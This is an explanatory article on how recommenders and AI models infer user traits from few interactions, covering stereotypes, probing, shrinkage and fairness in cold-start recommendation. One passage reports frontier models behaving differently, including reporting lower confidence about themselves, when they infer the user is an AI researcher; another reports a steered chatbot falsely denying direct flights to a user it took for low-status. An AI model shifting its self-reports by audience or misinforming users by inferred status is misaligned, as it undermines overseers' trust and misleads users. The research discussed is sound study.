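# Errors and unfairness in user models built from only a few interactions

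## What is a user model, and where does it come from after a few messages?

A user model is a system's overall representation of what its user knows, wants, intends and is like. Recommender systems, online platforms and AI assistants build user models, and they usually start acting on them within a few clicks or messages.

Suppose someone types to an assistant, "how much paracetamol can i take in a day? my back is killing me and i've got a shift at 6", reads the reply, and adds, "ok and is wine a no". From these fewer than thirty words, an assistant might guess at the writer's competence, intent, preferences and identity. It might infer from "killing me", and from the absence of any milligrams, that the writer has no medical training. "Can i take" suggests that the writer wants to treat their own pain rather than a child's or a patient's, and the clipped second message suggests a preference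 for short answers. "Paracetamol" is the everyday word in Britain, India and Australia but not in the United States, and "shift" suggests hourly work, from which the assistant might go on to guess income and schooling. The writer stated none of this. A nurse with a bad back could have sent the same words before an early start on the ward, and explaining to her what a milligram is would waste her time.

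The problem is older than chatbots. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) describes a phone call to a drug company from someone who wants information about one of its products. The right answer depends on whether the caller is a doctor, a patient or an official of the FDA, the American drug regulator. The person who answers collects a few facts about the caller and fills in the rest from general knowledge of doctors, patients and officials.

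### The basic terms

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a study of the inner workings of language models, defines the user model more narrowly, as only the inferences a model makes about the user during their interaction. The wider definition also includes what the user has said outright. A profile is the part of a user model that a system stores and reuses, such as a list of interests or a set of memory notes. A prior is what the system assumes about a person before it has any evidence from that person. In a cold start, the system has little or no data about the person it must serve, so it relies mostly on the prior.

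Implicit personalization means changing an answer because of traits that the user never stated but the system inferred from the conversation. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with the question "What color is a football?" The spelling suggests that the user is American, so the answer is brown. A user who writes "colour" probably means the black and white ball. The paper defines implicit personalization as two steps, inferring a user's background and then tailoring the response to it. A system can infer the background without tailoring its response. It could also mention both balls, which takes only a few extra words.

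The information a system stores about a user also differs from what it infers. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks for help with a short email requesting sick leave. The system can store her request as a fact. It can only infer her role at work, her relationship with her manager and the state of her health, because she mentioned none of them, and it needs outside knowledge about workplaces to do so.

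Systems guess about their users because people do not want to answer a long list of questions before starting a task, especially if they will use the system only once or twice, as Rich (1983) argued in *Users are individuals*. Their answers are also not always reliable. A student, for example, cannot list the things he wrongly believes. Rich proposed starting from the known characteristics of the whole user community, letting the person begin at once, and revising the model as evidence came in. Someone who opens with a run of advanced commands is probably an expert, and someone whose first commands fail is probably a novice. She accepted that most of what such a model contains will be guesswork.

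### Grundy, a program that used stereotypes on purpose

Rich had already built such a program, Grundy, which acted as a librarian and recommended novels to strangers. Its main tool was the stereotype, a set of traits assumed of a person because they seem to belong to a group. Rich used the word neutrally, as the name of a data structure.

Each stereotype in Grundy was a list of traits. Each trait had a value, commonly on a scale from −5 to +5, and a rating from 0 to 1,000 for how confidently the stereotype predicted it. SPORTS-PERSON, for instance, predicted a strong taste for thrills (+5, rating 700) and a strong dislike of romance (−5, rating 500). The triggers that activated stereotypes also had ratings. Not watching television, for example, activated NON-TV-PERSON, a stereotype of someone educated and serious, with a rating of 800. Rich acknowledged in a note beside this trigger that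 the person might just be unable to afford a television.

In a sample dialogue, a new user gives Grundy his name as John Greene. Grundy activates ANY-PERSON, which serves as its prior by assigning middling values with very low ratings, and also MAN, because of the name "John". It asks him for words that describe him, and his answers include "humorous", "jewish", "playful" and "eccentric". From MAN it infers that he tolerates violence and dislikes romance. From "jewish" it infers that his politics are liberal, so it suggests a novel about a young woman who trains as a nun and backs out just before her final vows. He declines. Grundy then checks its reasons for the choice, starting with those it rates as most doubtful, until it finds that he has no interest in the relationship of man to God. It corrects that entry, and two suggestions later he accepts a Thomas Pynchon novel.

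When several stereotypes applied to one trait, Grundy averaged them, weighted by their ratings, and lowered the combined rating if they disagreed. It also recorded which stereotypes had supplied each entry. Rich prints the record of a woman who had told the program two things about herself, that she was a feminist and an intellectual. A good part of the record came from neither. Her supposed liking for romance (+3, rating 696) and intolerance of violence (−5, rating 597) came entirely from the WOMAN stereotype, which Grundy had activated because of her first name.

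Rich tested Grundy on 23 people. When Grundy used its user models, they said they might like 102 of its suggestions and would not like 39, a success rate of 72 percent. When it chose books at random, they said they might like 54 and would not like 60, a success rate of 47 percent. Some of this improvement may have come from how Grundy described the books, because it chose which features to describe based on the user model in the first condition and at random in the second. The test also measured only whether a book sounded good, since participants did not have to read any of the books.

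The stereotypes themselves could change. After each new piece of information Grundy moved the relevant stereotype's value a little way towards it:

new value = (c × old value + observed value) / (c + 1)

Here c is a constant that sets how slowly the stereotype changes. If c were 9, a predicted taste for suspense of +4 would fall to +3.5 after one user whose taste was −1. During the test, the MAN stereotype lost much of its predicted liking for suspense and fast plots. Rich had written it for adult American men in general, but the men who used the program were mostly intellectuals who liked philosophical novels. She would have preferred to let early evidence change the values a lot and later evidence only a little, but that meant storing a count of the evidence behind every prediction, which she judged to be too much overhead.

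### Where a user model sits today

Grundy stored its user model as a table that anyone could print. Current systems store user models in three kinds of places, only one of which is easy to read.

In many recommender systems, the user model is a list of numbers learned from clicks, ratings or purchases. The system scores each item by how well the item's own numbers match the user's. No single number need mean anything that a person could name. Learned models can still resemble Rich's scheme, though. *CURP* (2026), a method for simulating users, represents each person using a shared set of learned prototypes, an idea taken from a psychological theory in which identity is a blend of social prototypes such as "Teenager". Rich, by contrast, wrote the contents of SPORTS-PERSON by hand.

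Some user models consist of written notes that people can read. ChatGPT's saved memories, for example, are short statements extracted from past conversations, which the system later feeds back to the model. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) describes a similar approach in older dialogue systems, where a separate component extracted facts about the user and stored them as text or numbers. A person can check and delete a note, but the system may not interpret it as the person would. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) found that editing the written profiles used by a recommender did change the model's internal representations of users. But when the study grouped 1,500 users by those representations, the groups reflected how the profiles were worded and matched the genres the users actually read no better than chance.

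The third place is the internal activity of a language model, the numbers it computes as it processes a conversation. Any user model that forms there is a by-product of predicting text, not something a person entered, and the user cannot see it. The three places also affect one another, because a memory note or an account detail becomes internal activity as soon as the model reads it. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues point out in *user awareness in frontier models* that coding tools such as Claude Code give the model the user's email address. The model can then start making inferences about the user before the first request. The paper found that frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5, can behave differently when they infer that the user is a recognized AI researcher, for example by reporting lower confidence about their own behavior.

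### Reading and changing the internal picture

Researchers usually read a language model's internal activity with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to pick out one property, such as the user's age. Each layer of the model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Training finds weights that give the right answer on labelled examples. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama-2-Chat-13B, which uses 5,120 numbers per list. Chen and colleagues had language models write thousands of conversations for users of a given age, gender, education or social status. They appended "I think the age of this user is" (or the gender, and so on) to the conversations and trained probes on the activity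 at the end of that phrase. The best probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time on conversations held back from training.

Steering runs the process in the other direction. The weights define a direction in the space of internal activity, and adding a multiple of that direction while the model writes pushes its picture of the user one way or the other. Asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot at first offered both direct and connecting flights; after the researchers pushed its activity towards low social status, it asserted that there were no direct flights. For each attribute they steered the answers to 30 questions in opposite directions, and another model, GPT-4, could tell which answer belonged to which kind of user in 93 to 100 percent of cases. (They also built a dashboard that shows users these guesses.)

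The probe scores are weaker evidence of a user model than they seemed in 2024. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on short runs of words and letters from the same conversations, without using a language model. It did about as well as the published probes, scoring 98 percent against their 98 for age, 92 against 94 for gender, and 97 against 96 for education. The role-played users' wording revealed these traits, so a probe could succeed by picking up their vocabulary. Garg concludes that such accuracies cannot establish a user model but do not rule one out either.

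The steering results escape this objection, since a word counter cannot change an answer about flights. But they show only that artificially changing a model's internal activity changes its answer, not that the same process occurs in ordinary use. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) come closer to showing this in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They gave five models pairs of conversations that differed only in whether they contained hints about the user's race, gender or age, asked for film recommendations, and measured how much the internal activity differed within each pair. For the hints that changed recommendations most, larger internal differences generally went with larger changes in the films, with correlations of up to 0.87. Where the hints did not change the recommendations, the link was weak. In some models, removing the internal difference suppressed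 the change in recommendations. This is fairly good evidence that some kind of user model influences these systems' answers. All five are small models with open weights, though, because probing and steering require access that the makers of the leading commercial models do not give to outsiders.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on conversations in which the user announces a trait scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 when tested on similar conversations. The probes scored only about 0.4 on natural conversations, where the task was to predict what the model itself would answer about its user. The team therefore trained on natural conversations instead. They compressed the model's activity into 128 numbers from which a second copy of the model, which was not given the conversation, could reproduce the first copy's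 answers about the user. Steering through those numbers changed the targeted answer 78 percent of the time in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 21 percent for the ordinary method, but it also changed 37 percent of the answers about other traits.

Holmov and colleagues also found something like a prior. Averaged over many conversations, the internal picture of the user in all three models they tested was of a European man who was middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned. Confidence was high only for the good intentions. The average is not strictly a prior, because it was taken after the models had read something from each user, and Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of conversations shaped it. It still resembles Rich's ANY-PERSON, except that nobody chose its values.

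### Three ways to go wrong

The plainest error is a wrong guess. The assistant takes the nurse for a layperson and explains milligrams to her.

A guess can also be right but held too confidently. Suppose that eight in ten people who send the paracetamol message have no medical training, and the assistant treats it as certain that each sender has none. It will be right about most of them but overestimate how much it knows. This is poor calibration, a mismatch between stated confidence and how often guesses prove right. The harm comes later, when one of the eight, who has lived with a liver condition for years, starts quoting her test results and the assistant goes on explaining what a liver does. Overconfidence also makes wrong guesses worse. Grundy predicted that ten of its users would be interested in the conflict between art and science, and nine were. The tenth, who was definitely not,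 fitted three stereotypes that predicted the interest, more than all but one of the others. Grundy counted agreement among stereotypes as confirmation, but stereotypes triggered by the same few words of self-description are hardly independent evidence.

The remaining error can occur even when the user model is accurate. A week later, the writer with the bad back asks for a birthday poem for a friend, and the poem mentions lumbar pain. This is over-personalization, the use of facts or guesses about the user that are irrelevant to the request. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) counts three forms of it: bringing up irrelevant details, giving near-identical answers to different questions, and siding with the user against the facts. It tests assistants with and without memory on 1,700 items. On questions unrelated to the user's stored interests, GPT-4o-mini without memory scored 99.9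 out of 100 for leaving out personal details. It scored 77.6 with a simple system that looks up past conversations and 38.0 with a more elaborate one that summarizes the user's character. The memory systems kept retrieving notes even when none was relevant, and the models then gave those notes more than twice as much weight as the question, measured by the attention each received.

A system can make this last error even when its profile is completely accurate, so better guesses will not fix it. The ChatGPT users whom Monteiro and colleagues interviewed were uncomfortable with inferences that misrepresented them, but also with some correct ones that they wanted hidden or thought the system did not need.

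## Why does a short history pull a profile towards a stereotype?

Grundy fell back on its WOMAN stereotype because it had little other information about the user. Relying on group information is often statistically sound. A single message is unreliable evidence about its writer, because a nurse in a hurry can sound like a novice, and a novice who has just read the leaflet can sound well informed. A system that pulls its estimate of each person towards the average for similar people will therefore make smaller errors overall than one that takes every message at face value. Statisticians call this shrinkage. It requires no prejudice, and it is strongest at the start of a conversation.

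### How much should one message count?

Suppose a system scores each user's knowledge of medicines from 0 to 100. Within a group of similar users, true scores vary around the group mean with a standard deviation of τ. Each message gives a signal of the writer's score, equal to the true score plus a random error with a standard deviation of σ. If the errors in different messages are independent, the average of n signals has an error variance of σ²/n. The system combines the two sources of information:

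estimate = w × (average of the person's own signals) + (1 − w) × (group mean)

If w is 1, the system trusts the messages completely, and if w is 0, it ignores them. For any value in between, the noise in the messages enters the estimate with weight w, and the person's true distance from the group mean enters with weight 1 − w. The expected squared error is therefore

w² × σ²/n + (1 − w)² × τ²

This is smallest where its derivative is zero, which happens when w × σ²/n = (1 − w) × τ². Solving for w gives

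w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

The person's own messages should get more weight when there are more of them, when they are less noisy, and when group members differ a lot from one another. If true scores and errors both follow bell curves, no other rule has a smaller expected squared error.

The same weight can be written as n / (n + σ²/τ²), so the group mean counts for as much as σ²/τ² messages from the person. Early messages therefore move the estimate more than later ones. Rich would have liked Grundy's stereotypes to behave this way.

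In this invented example, a system sorts its users by whether they signed up with a university email address. Those who did have an average score of 60, and the others average 40. In both groups τ is 15 and σ is 30, so the group mean counts for as much as four messages (900/225). Ruth and Dana are both nurses with a true score of 70, but Ruth signed up with her old university address and Dana with a free one. The assistant gives novice-level explanations whenever its estimate of a user's score is below 50.

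| Messages | Weight on own messages | Ruth's expected estimate | Dana's expected estimate | Chance that Dana's estimate is below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 62 | 46 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 65 | 55 | 25% |
| 20 | 0.83 | 68 | 65 | under 1% |

Ruth's chance of falling below the cut-off of 50 never exceeds 3 percent. After one message, she stays above it if her writing suggests a score of at least 10, while Dana's has to suggest at least 90. By the twentieth message the two women get nearly the same treatment, but many people who ask about paracetamol leave after two messages.

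Economists call this statistical discrimination. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) defines it as using an observable trait as a proxy for an unobservable one that matters to the decision. Older economic theory had explained unequal pay by employers' dislike of certain groups. *The statistical theory of racism and sexism* (Phelps, 1972) described an employer who dislikes nobody but sees only a test score and the applicant's race or sex, and predicts productivity from both. *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) restated the model using the formula above, where w is the reliability of the test, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in skill.

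### Groups that differ only in how well the system reads them

Shrinkage can treat people unequally even when their groups have the same average. Suppose that first-language and second-language writers both average 50, with τ at 15 for each group. The system misjudges second-language writers more often, in both directions, so σ is 45 for them and 30 for first-language writers. It therefore takes nine messages from a second-language writer to match the weight of the group mean, but only four from a first-language writer. After one message, w is 0.1 for the second-language writer and 0.2 for the first-language writer. If both have a true score of 80, their expected estimates at that point are 53 and 56.

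Some real tests are less reliable for one group than for another. Aigner and Cain cite evidence that the SAT, the American college admission test, predicted college grades less well for Black students than for white ones. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar finding for poorer and richer students. Fang and Moro mention language barriers between employers and minorities as one possible cause, and such barriers would affect a written conversation at least as much as a job interview.

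A constant bias is different from noise. If clumsy English made everyone who wrote it seem 10 points less knowledgeable, a system could add the 10 points back, so Aigner and Cain treat such a bias as harmless. Their argument assumes that someone has measured the bias. If an assistant's makers have not, the assistant will not correct for it, and more messages will not help, because each one carries the same error.

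When the groups differ only in how noisy their signals are, high scorers' losses balance low scorers' gains. A second-language writer whose true score is 20 can expect an estimate of 47, against 44 for a first-language writer with the same score, and both groups' estimates average 50. Aigner and Cain concluded that Phelps's model did not describe economic discrimination, because groups of equal ability received equal average pay. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, distinguishes individual-level discrimination, where people with the same signal are treated differently, from group-level discrimination, where equally able groups do better or worse on average.

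The balance holds only if treatment changes in proportion to the estimate, which is not the case when an assistant switches between a simple and a technical answer. Suppose it gives the technical answer only to people it estimates above 60. A quarter of each group truly scores above 60, but after one message about 7 percent of first-language writers get the technical answer and fewer than 2 percent of second-language writers do. Aigner and Cain describe the same effect for employers who hire only from the top of the range. A cut-off below the average reverses the effect, because second-language writers are then less likely to be rated low. If the assistant gives extra help to anyone it estimates below 40, about 7 percent of first-language writers get the help and fewer than 2 percent of second-language writers do. People whom the system estimates poorly get the answer meant for an average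 person, whether they need more than that or less.

Caution adds to the problem. Aigner and Cain show that an employer who dislikes risk will pay less to the group with the less reliable test, because more uncertainty remains about each of its members. An assistant whose designers would rather bore an expert than confuse a beginner might similarly give simpler answers to people whose expertise is less certain. Aigner and Cain doubted that the effect on wages was large, since big firms can absorb the risk of misjudging a few workers. For an assistant, the size of the effect depends on how much worse its designers think it is to confuse people than to bore them.

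### Right on average and wrong for the untypical

Dana could complain that the system underrates her, its makers could reply that its estimates are accurate, and both would be right. The makers are averaging over users who look alike to the system. Among users without a university address whom it puts at 46 after one message, the average true score is 46. Dana is averaging over users who know as much as she does. Among users without a university address who have a true score of 70, as she does, the average estimate after one message is also 46, which is 24 points too low.

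*Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) proves two results about a lender's risk scores. The average ability of people with a given score equals that score, whichever group they belong to. But the average score of people with a given ability differs between groups, because it is a weighted average of that ability (weight w) and their group's mean (weight 1 − w). Estimates are therefore too low on average for people above their group's mean and too high for people below it, by (1 − w) times their distance from the mean.

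In the email address example, the mistakes differ greatly between the two groups. After one message, the assistant gives a novice's explanation to 84 percent of the people without a university address who do not need it, but to only 4 percent of such people in the university group. Among the university group's novices, 84 percent miss the explanation they need. Even an estimate that is right on average leaves a lot of uncertainty about each person. Of the users without a university address whom the system puts at 46, about 38 percent truly score above 50.

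Hiding the email address from the system would not necessarily help. Reich used data from an American census survey to predict who would keep up with rent, mortgage and utility payments two years later. The model used only each person's assets, debts and monthly income, not their education. It was still less likely to approve people who had not studied beyond high school, both among those who went on to pay and among those who did not. Income and assets differ between the two education groups, so scores built from them still shrink towards different averages. The same could happen in a conversation. An assistant that has never stored a user's education may still treat the word "shift" or a missing capital letter as weak evidence about what the user knows.

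Reich also proves that this is hard to avoid. When predictions are uncertain and the groups' averages differ, qualified members of both groups can be approved at the same rate only if the lower-average group makes up a larger share of those approved than of those who deserve approval, or if the predictions are more accurate for that group.

Aigner and Cain noticed the same pattern in the case where Phelps assumed that Black workers had lower average skill. They did not count it as economic discrimination, because each group's pay matched its productivity. But they acknowledged that Black workers would earn less than white workers at every level of ability, and called this inequality "profoundly disturbing". Treatment based on an accurate group average may therefore still be unfair. Their one consolation was that the inequality should shrink as employers learned more about each worker, but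 a user model built from only two messages has little information about the individual.

### When the group average is itself wrong

All of this assumes that the system's group means are true. Suppose instead that users without a university address also average 60, but the system wrongly starts them at 40. Dana's expected estimate after one message is still 46, and no one could tell from her conversation that the prior was false. The error is visible only across the whole group, because overestimates and underestimates no longer cancel out as they would with a true prior, however short the history. The group's estimates would average 44 after one message, 50 after four and about 57 after twenty, when the true average is 60.

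Detecting a false prior therefore requires an independent measure of what the group's members know, and even researchers who study employers have often skipped this step. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) reviewed research on discrimination published in ten journals between 1990 and 2018. Fewer than 7 percent of the papers allowed in their analysis for the possibility that the beliefs behind the discrimination were false. Bohren and colleagues show that researchers who don't allow for this will mistake an employer's factual error for dislike of a group.

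Mistaken beliefs about a group can arise in two ways. People may exaggerate whatever sets the group apart, as when someone who knows that Florida has more old people than other states concludes that most Floridians are old. People can also be right about a population but wrong about the part of it they deal with. For example, an employer may know the average skill of two groups but not realize that only the best members of one group apply.

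Escudé and colleagues show that the second mistake has the same effect in their model as a false belief. An assistant can easily make this mistake, and it may also be what went wrong with Grundy's MAN stereotype. A language model might accurately estimate what people with free email addresses know about medicines and still underestimate what those who ask it about drug interactions know, since many of them may be nurses.

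Some evidence suggests that language models' priors about people vary in quality. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) asked a language model to predict people's preferences before seeing any of their choices, using data from seven surveys on subjects such as travel, beer and credit cards. Giving the model details about each person improved accuracy in three surveys and reduced it in four, though only one of the reductions was statistically significant. For London travellers, where the details included whether the person could drive and whether the household had a car, accuracy rose from 47 to 62 percent. For credit cards, where the details were only the customer's age, gender and income, it fell from 66 to 63 percent. The credit card result shows that a plausible stereotype can make predictions less accurate than they would be without it, but two surveys are too few to show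 that concrete facts help and demographic ones mislead.

More evidence weakens a false prior, but this does not benefit everyone. Escudé and colleagues separate two effects of better information on pay. It lets firms match workers to more suitable tasks, which never lowers average pay. It also corrects firms' beliefs, which raises pay for a group they had underrated and lowers it for one they had overrated. In one of their examples, three quarters of the workers are highly productive, but firms believe that only a quarter are. Full information raises average pay from 0.375 to 0.8125, and a little over half of the gain comes from correcting the belief. Similarly, an assistant that overrates a group would give it more demanding answers at first and simpler ones later.

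### How well does a conversation fit the model?

Aigner and Cain assumed that employers know the true group means, because competitors with better judgment would drive out those who do not. This assumption may not hold for an assistant, which probably faces less of that pressure. A nurse who gets a beginner's answer about paracetamol can usually still find the number she wanted and leave, and the conversation looks like a success to the company. Bohren and colleagues note that false beliefs persist where decisions bring little feedback. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) models firms that hire one worker at a time and learn from the results, and finds that they can keep underestimating a group even when it is identical to the others.

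The formula also needs the right value of τ, the spread within the group, which language models seem to estimate badly. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked their model for a plausible range around each of its guesses about Swiss travellers, they had to widen the ranges about sixteenfold before the system could learn properly from the travellers' choices. If the system in the email example made an error of that size, it would take τ to be 15/16 of a point instead of 15. After Dana had written twenty messages, they would then have a weight of 2 percent instead of 83 percent, and she could expect an estimate of just under 41. A stereotype with an accurate average can therefore do lasting damage if the system underestimates how much people in the group differ. However, nobody programs the shrinkage formula into a language model, so a model may use evidence better or worse than this.

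Messages in one conversation are also not independent samples. Someone typing on a phone after a night shift will be terse in all of them. If the errors in any two of Dana's messages have a correlation of 0.3, the error variance of the average never falls below 0.3 × σ², however many messages she sends. The best possible w then never rises above 0.45, and the expected estimate for her would level off at about 54. A system that wrongly treated the messages as independent would move further towards her own signals, but it would be too confident in them, much as Grundy was when its stereotypes agreed.

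An employer usually knows which group an applicant belongs to. An assistant often has to infer the group from the same words it uses to judge skill. If it gives Dana a 70 percent chance of belonging to the group that averages 40 and a 30 percent chance of belonging to the one that averages 60, its prior mean for her is 46. Uncertainty about the group softens the stereotype in this case, because a system that picked the more likely group would start her at 40.

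The bell curve is another simplification, because knowledge of medicines may come in two clumps, with most people near the bottom and health workers near the top. If so, a single sentence that only a health worker would write should move the estimate most of the way at once, which a fixed weight of 0.2 would not allow. A user can have the same effect by saying that she is a nurse, an option that Phelps's applicant did not have. The formula best describes what happens to people who give only faint clues about themselves, as most do when they ask a quick question.

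Finally, a user's next message depends on the assistant's last answer, whereas an applicant's test score does not depend on what the employer thinks of her. Someone who gets a simple explanation may ask a simple follow-up question, which then looks like confirmation that they needed one. Fang and Moro describe a related effect in a model where workers choose how much to invest in their skills. Workers whose signals are less reliable invest less, in proportion to w, because employers will notice less of the improvement. If users respond in the same way, those whom an assistant misreads will have less reason to phrase their questions carefully, and their messages will become even weaker evidence of what they know.

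## What has research on recommender systems found about new users?

The email address example used invented nurses and scores, but research on recommender systems provides real measurements. A shop or streaming service records what people choose, so researchers can hide some of a person's choices from the system and check whether it predicts them. They can compare the results for people with long and short histories, or for men and women.

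### Why comparing people fails for a newcomer

Most recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the choices of people who chose similarly in the past. Someone who has rated forty films will have agreed with certain other users on many of them, and those users' other favorites make good suggestions. Someone who has rated only *Titanic* agrees with a huge number of people who have little else in common, and the system can't match someone who has rated nothing to anyone.

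Recommender systems that represent each user as a list of learned numbers have trouble with new users, because training adjusts a user's numbers only through that user's own choices. *On Inherited Popularity Bias in Cold-Start Item Recommendation* (Meehan and Pauwels, 2025) notes that such a system cannot make predictions about a user or item for which it has no numbers.

In *Transferable Fairness for Cold-Start Recommendation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained four recommenders on established users, then tested them on newcomers represented by random numbers. For each newcomer, they mixed one film the person had watched with 100 others and counted a success if the system ranked it in the top ten. Guessing would succeed about 10 percent of the time. The recommenders succeeded 12 to 36 percent of the time with films and 8 to 18 percent with music. When the training data also included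 the newcomers' own few choices, success rose to about 60 percent for films and 44 to 50 percent for music.

### The usual remedies and their risks

The simplest remedy is to show newcomers whatever is popular, but how well this works depends on the subject. Li and colleagues propose a method that includes a version for people with no history. It starts from random numbers and transforms them until a classifier cannot tell them from the numbers that represent established users. The random numbers contain no information about the new user, so any improvement must come from what users like in general. This version succeeded 49 to 54 percent of the time with films but only 10 to 21 percent with music, where tastes presumably differ more.

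Popular items suit people whose tastes are close to the average, but children's tastes often aren't. *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains* (2025) builds on earlier work which found that children's favorite film and music genres differ from those of mainstream users.

A system can also guess that a new product will be popular because it resembles popular ones, much as people judge by stereotype. Meehan and Pauwels studied recommenders that ranked electronics nobody had yet bought, using only the products' text and pictures. One recommender gave 28 percent of all top-20 places to 50 of the 12,601 new products and never recommended 1,326 others. The favored products tended to resemble existing bestsellers, but many of them turned out to interest only a few people.

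Another remedy is to ask newcomers to rate a few items. Their ratings provide real evidence about them, but rating items takes the kind of effort that Rich thought people would resent. Much research has therefore focused on choosing the most informative questions. Some newer systems ask for a few keywords instead, according to the survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026).

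A system can also use demographic data, as Grundy did when it inferred a user's tastes from her first name. Age, gender and postcode are available before the first click, but inferences from them are wrong for anyone who isn't typical of their group.

The remaining remedy is to train a model to learn from few examples, which researchers call meta-learning. *Comprehensive Fair Meta-learned Recommender System* (Wei and He, 2022) describes how a well-known system called MeLU does this. For each past user, training starts from a shared set of values and adjusts them slightly to fit some of that user's ratings. It then measures the error on the user's other ratings and changes the shared starting values so that the same small adjustment would have worked better. After many users, the starting values amount to a prior that a few ratings can usefully adjust.

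### Who gets worse service?

People with short histories get worse recommendations. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, compared the most active 5 percent of users with everyone else in three categories of Amazon reviews. For groceries, a standard neural recommender had an F1 score of 36 out of 100 for the active users and 12.5 for the rest. F1 combines the share of the ten recommendations that were right with the share of the person's purchases they covered.

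Part of that gap comes from the measure. If the researchers held back only one of a person's purchases for testing, at least nine of the ten recommendations had to count as wrong, so the highest possible score was 18. But on a ranking measure without this ceiling, the gap was still 68 to 36. Nobody in these data was really new, since everyone had reviewed at least five products.

Li and colleagues then reordered the recommendations to limit the difference in F1 between the two groups. On the ranking measure, the majority's score rose 3 points, from 36 to 39, while the active users' score fell 18 points, from 68 to 50. The overall average still improved slightly because the majority is so large. A later reproduction, *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022), found that the method's effectiveness depended heavily on how researchers defined the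 advantaged group.

Recommender systems could serve people with short histories badly because five clicks reveal little about anyone, and because training may favor active users, who supply most of the data. *Are Big Recommendation Models Fair to Cold Users?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives some idea of how much each problem matters. The study used the news clicks of a million people, 11 percent of whom had five clicks or fewer. Its measure, AUC, is roughly the percent chance that a system ranks an article the person clicked above one they did not, so random guessing would score 50.

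The best small model scored 69.6 for people with longer histories and 63.3 for newcomers. The best large model, built on a pretrained language model, scored higher for both groups, at 71.2 and 65.3, but the gap of about six points hardly changed. In an example that Wu and colleagues tracked through training, the large model's score for newcomers began to fall after about 100,000 steps while its score for the others kept rising. Engineers normally keep the version with the best overall average. Doing so lowered newcomers' scores by 0.3 to 0.4 points with the large models, by less than 0.1 with the small ones, and by 0.55 on a commercial news platform with 18 million users.

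Favoring active users in this way therefore explains only a small part of the gap, but it is the easiest part for engineers to fix. The remedy, called BigFair, copies each training history, deletes half the clicks in the copy at random, and trains the model to make the same predictions from the copy as from the full history. This teaches the model to handle short histories. BigFair gave newcomers better recommendations than the version of the model chosen for their benefit, and recommendations for other users did not get worse.

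Age and gender matter too, but the evidence comes mostly from established users. *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, 2018) found that accuracy differed between demographic groups in two datasets, and that smaller groups did not always get the worse recommendations. A reproduction, *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021), found that women and older users got worse recommendations, but also that how much someone used the service strongly predicted recommendation quality. It left out music listeners with short histories, so it cannot show whether recommendations based on only a few interactions are worse for women than for men.

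### Removing gender from a newcomer's profile

Wei and He tested MeLU on new users' film ratings. Its predictions were off by 0.74 stars on average, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 for older methods. A simple classifier could identify users' gender perfectly from MeLU's numbers, which is unsurprising because gender was one of the details MeLU received. Changing only a user's recorded gender changed their average error by 0.26 stars. The difference in error between men and women was just 0.05 stars, about the same as with the older methods, so comparing only the group averages would not have shown how much each person's predictions depended on their recorded gender.

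Their own system, CLOVER, trains the recommender alongside a second model that predicts the user's gender. Training rewards the recommender for predicting ratings accurately and penalizes it when the second model predicts gender correctly. The classifier's score fell from 1.00 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance, and the effect of changing the recorded gender fell to 0.04 stars. The average error also fell slightly, to 0.73 stars, so MeLU had been relying on gender information it did not need. In a test on book ratings, where CLOVER removed age information, the error rose slightly, from 1.33 to 1.35 points on a ten-point scale.

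In their 2023 paper on newcomers, Li, Chen and colleagues tried to carry fairness over from established users to new ones. They wanted counterfactual fairness, meaning that a person's recommendations would stay the same if only their gender were different. They trained a filter that removes gender from the numbers representing established users but keeps what is useful for recommending. They then fitted newcomers' numbers to the few choices those users had made, while also making the numbers indistinguishable from the filtered ones. If gender can't be inferred from the filtered numbers, and the newcomers' numbers look just like them, it shouldn't be possible to infer gender from the newcomers' numbers either.

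With the simplest of the four recommenders, a classifier's score for guessing newcomers' gender fell from 0.68 to 0.55 for films and from 0.60 to 0.54 for music, while the success rate rose by about a point for both. The classifier's score measures whether gender can be recovered, not whether men and women get equally good recommendations. As Li and colleagues point out, the random numbers that had produced such poor recommendations for newcomers got the ideal score of 0.5 because they contained no information about anyone.

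More recent work applies similar ideas to recommenders built on language models. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) presents a method that removes sensitive attributes from such a system's internal activity, but the method depends strongly on users' histories, which new users lack.

### Letting a language model supply the prior

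A language model is trained on text about films, cars and credit cards, so it can make sensible suggestions to a new user who hasn't clicked on anything. *Efficient and Responsible Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) used a language model only for the users whom a conventional recommender served badly, and those users' recommendations improved.

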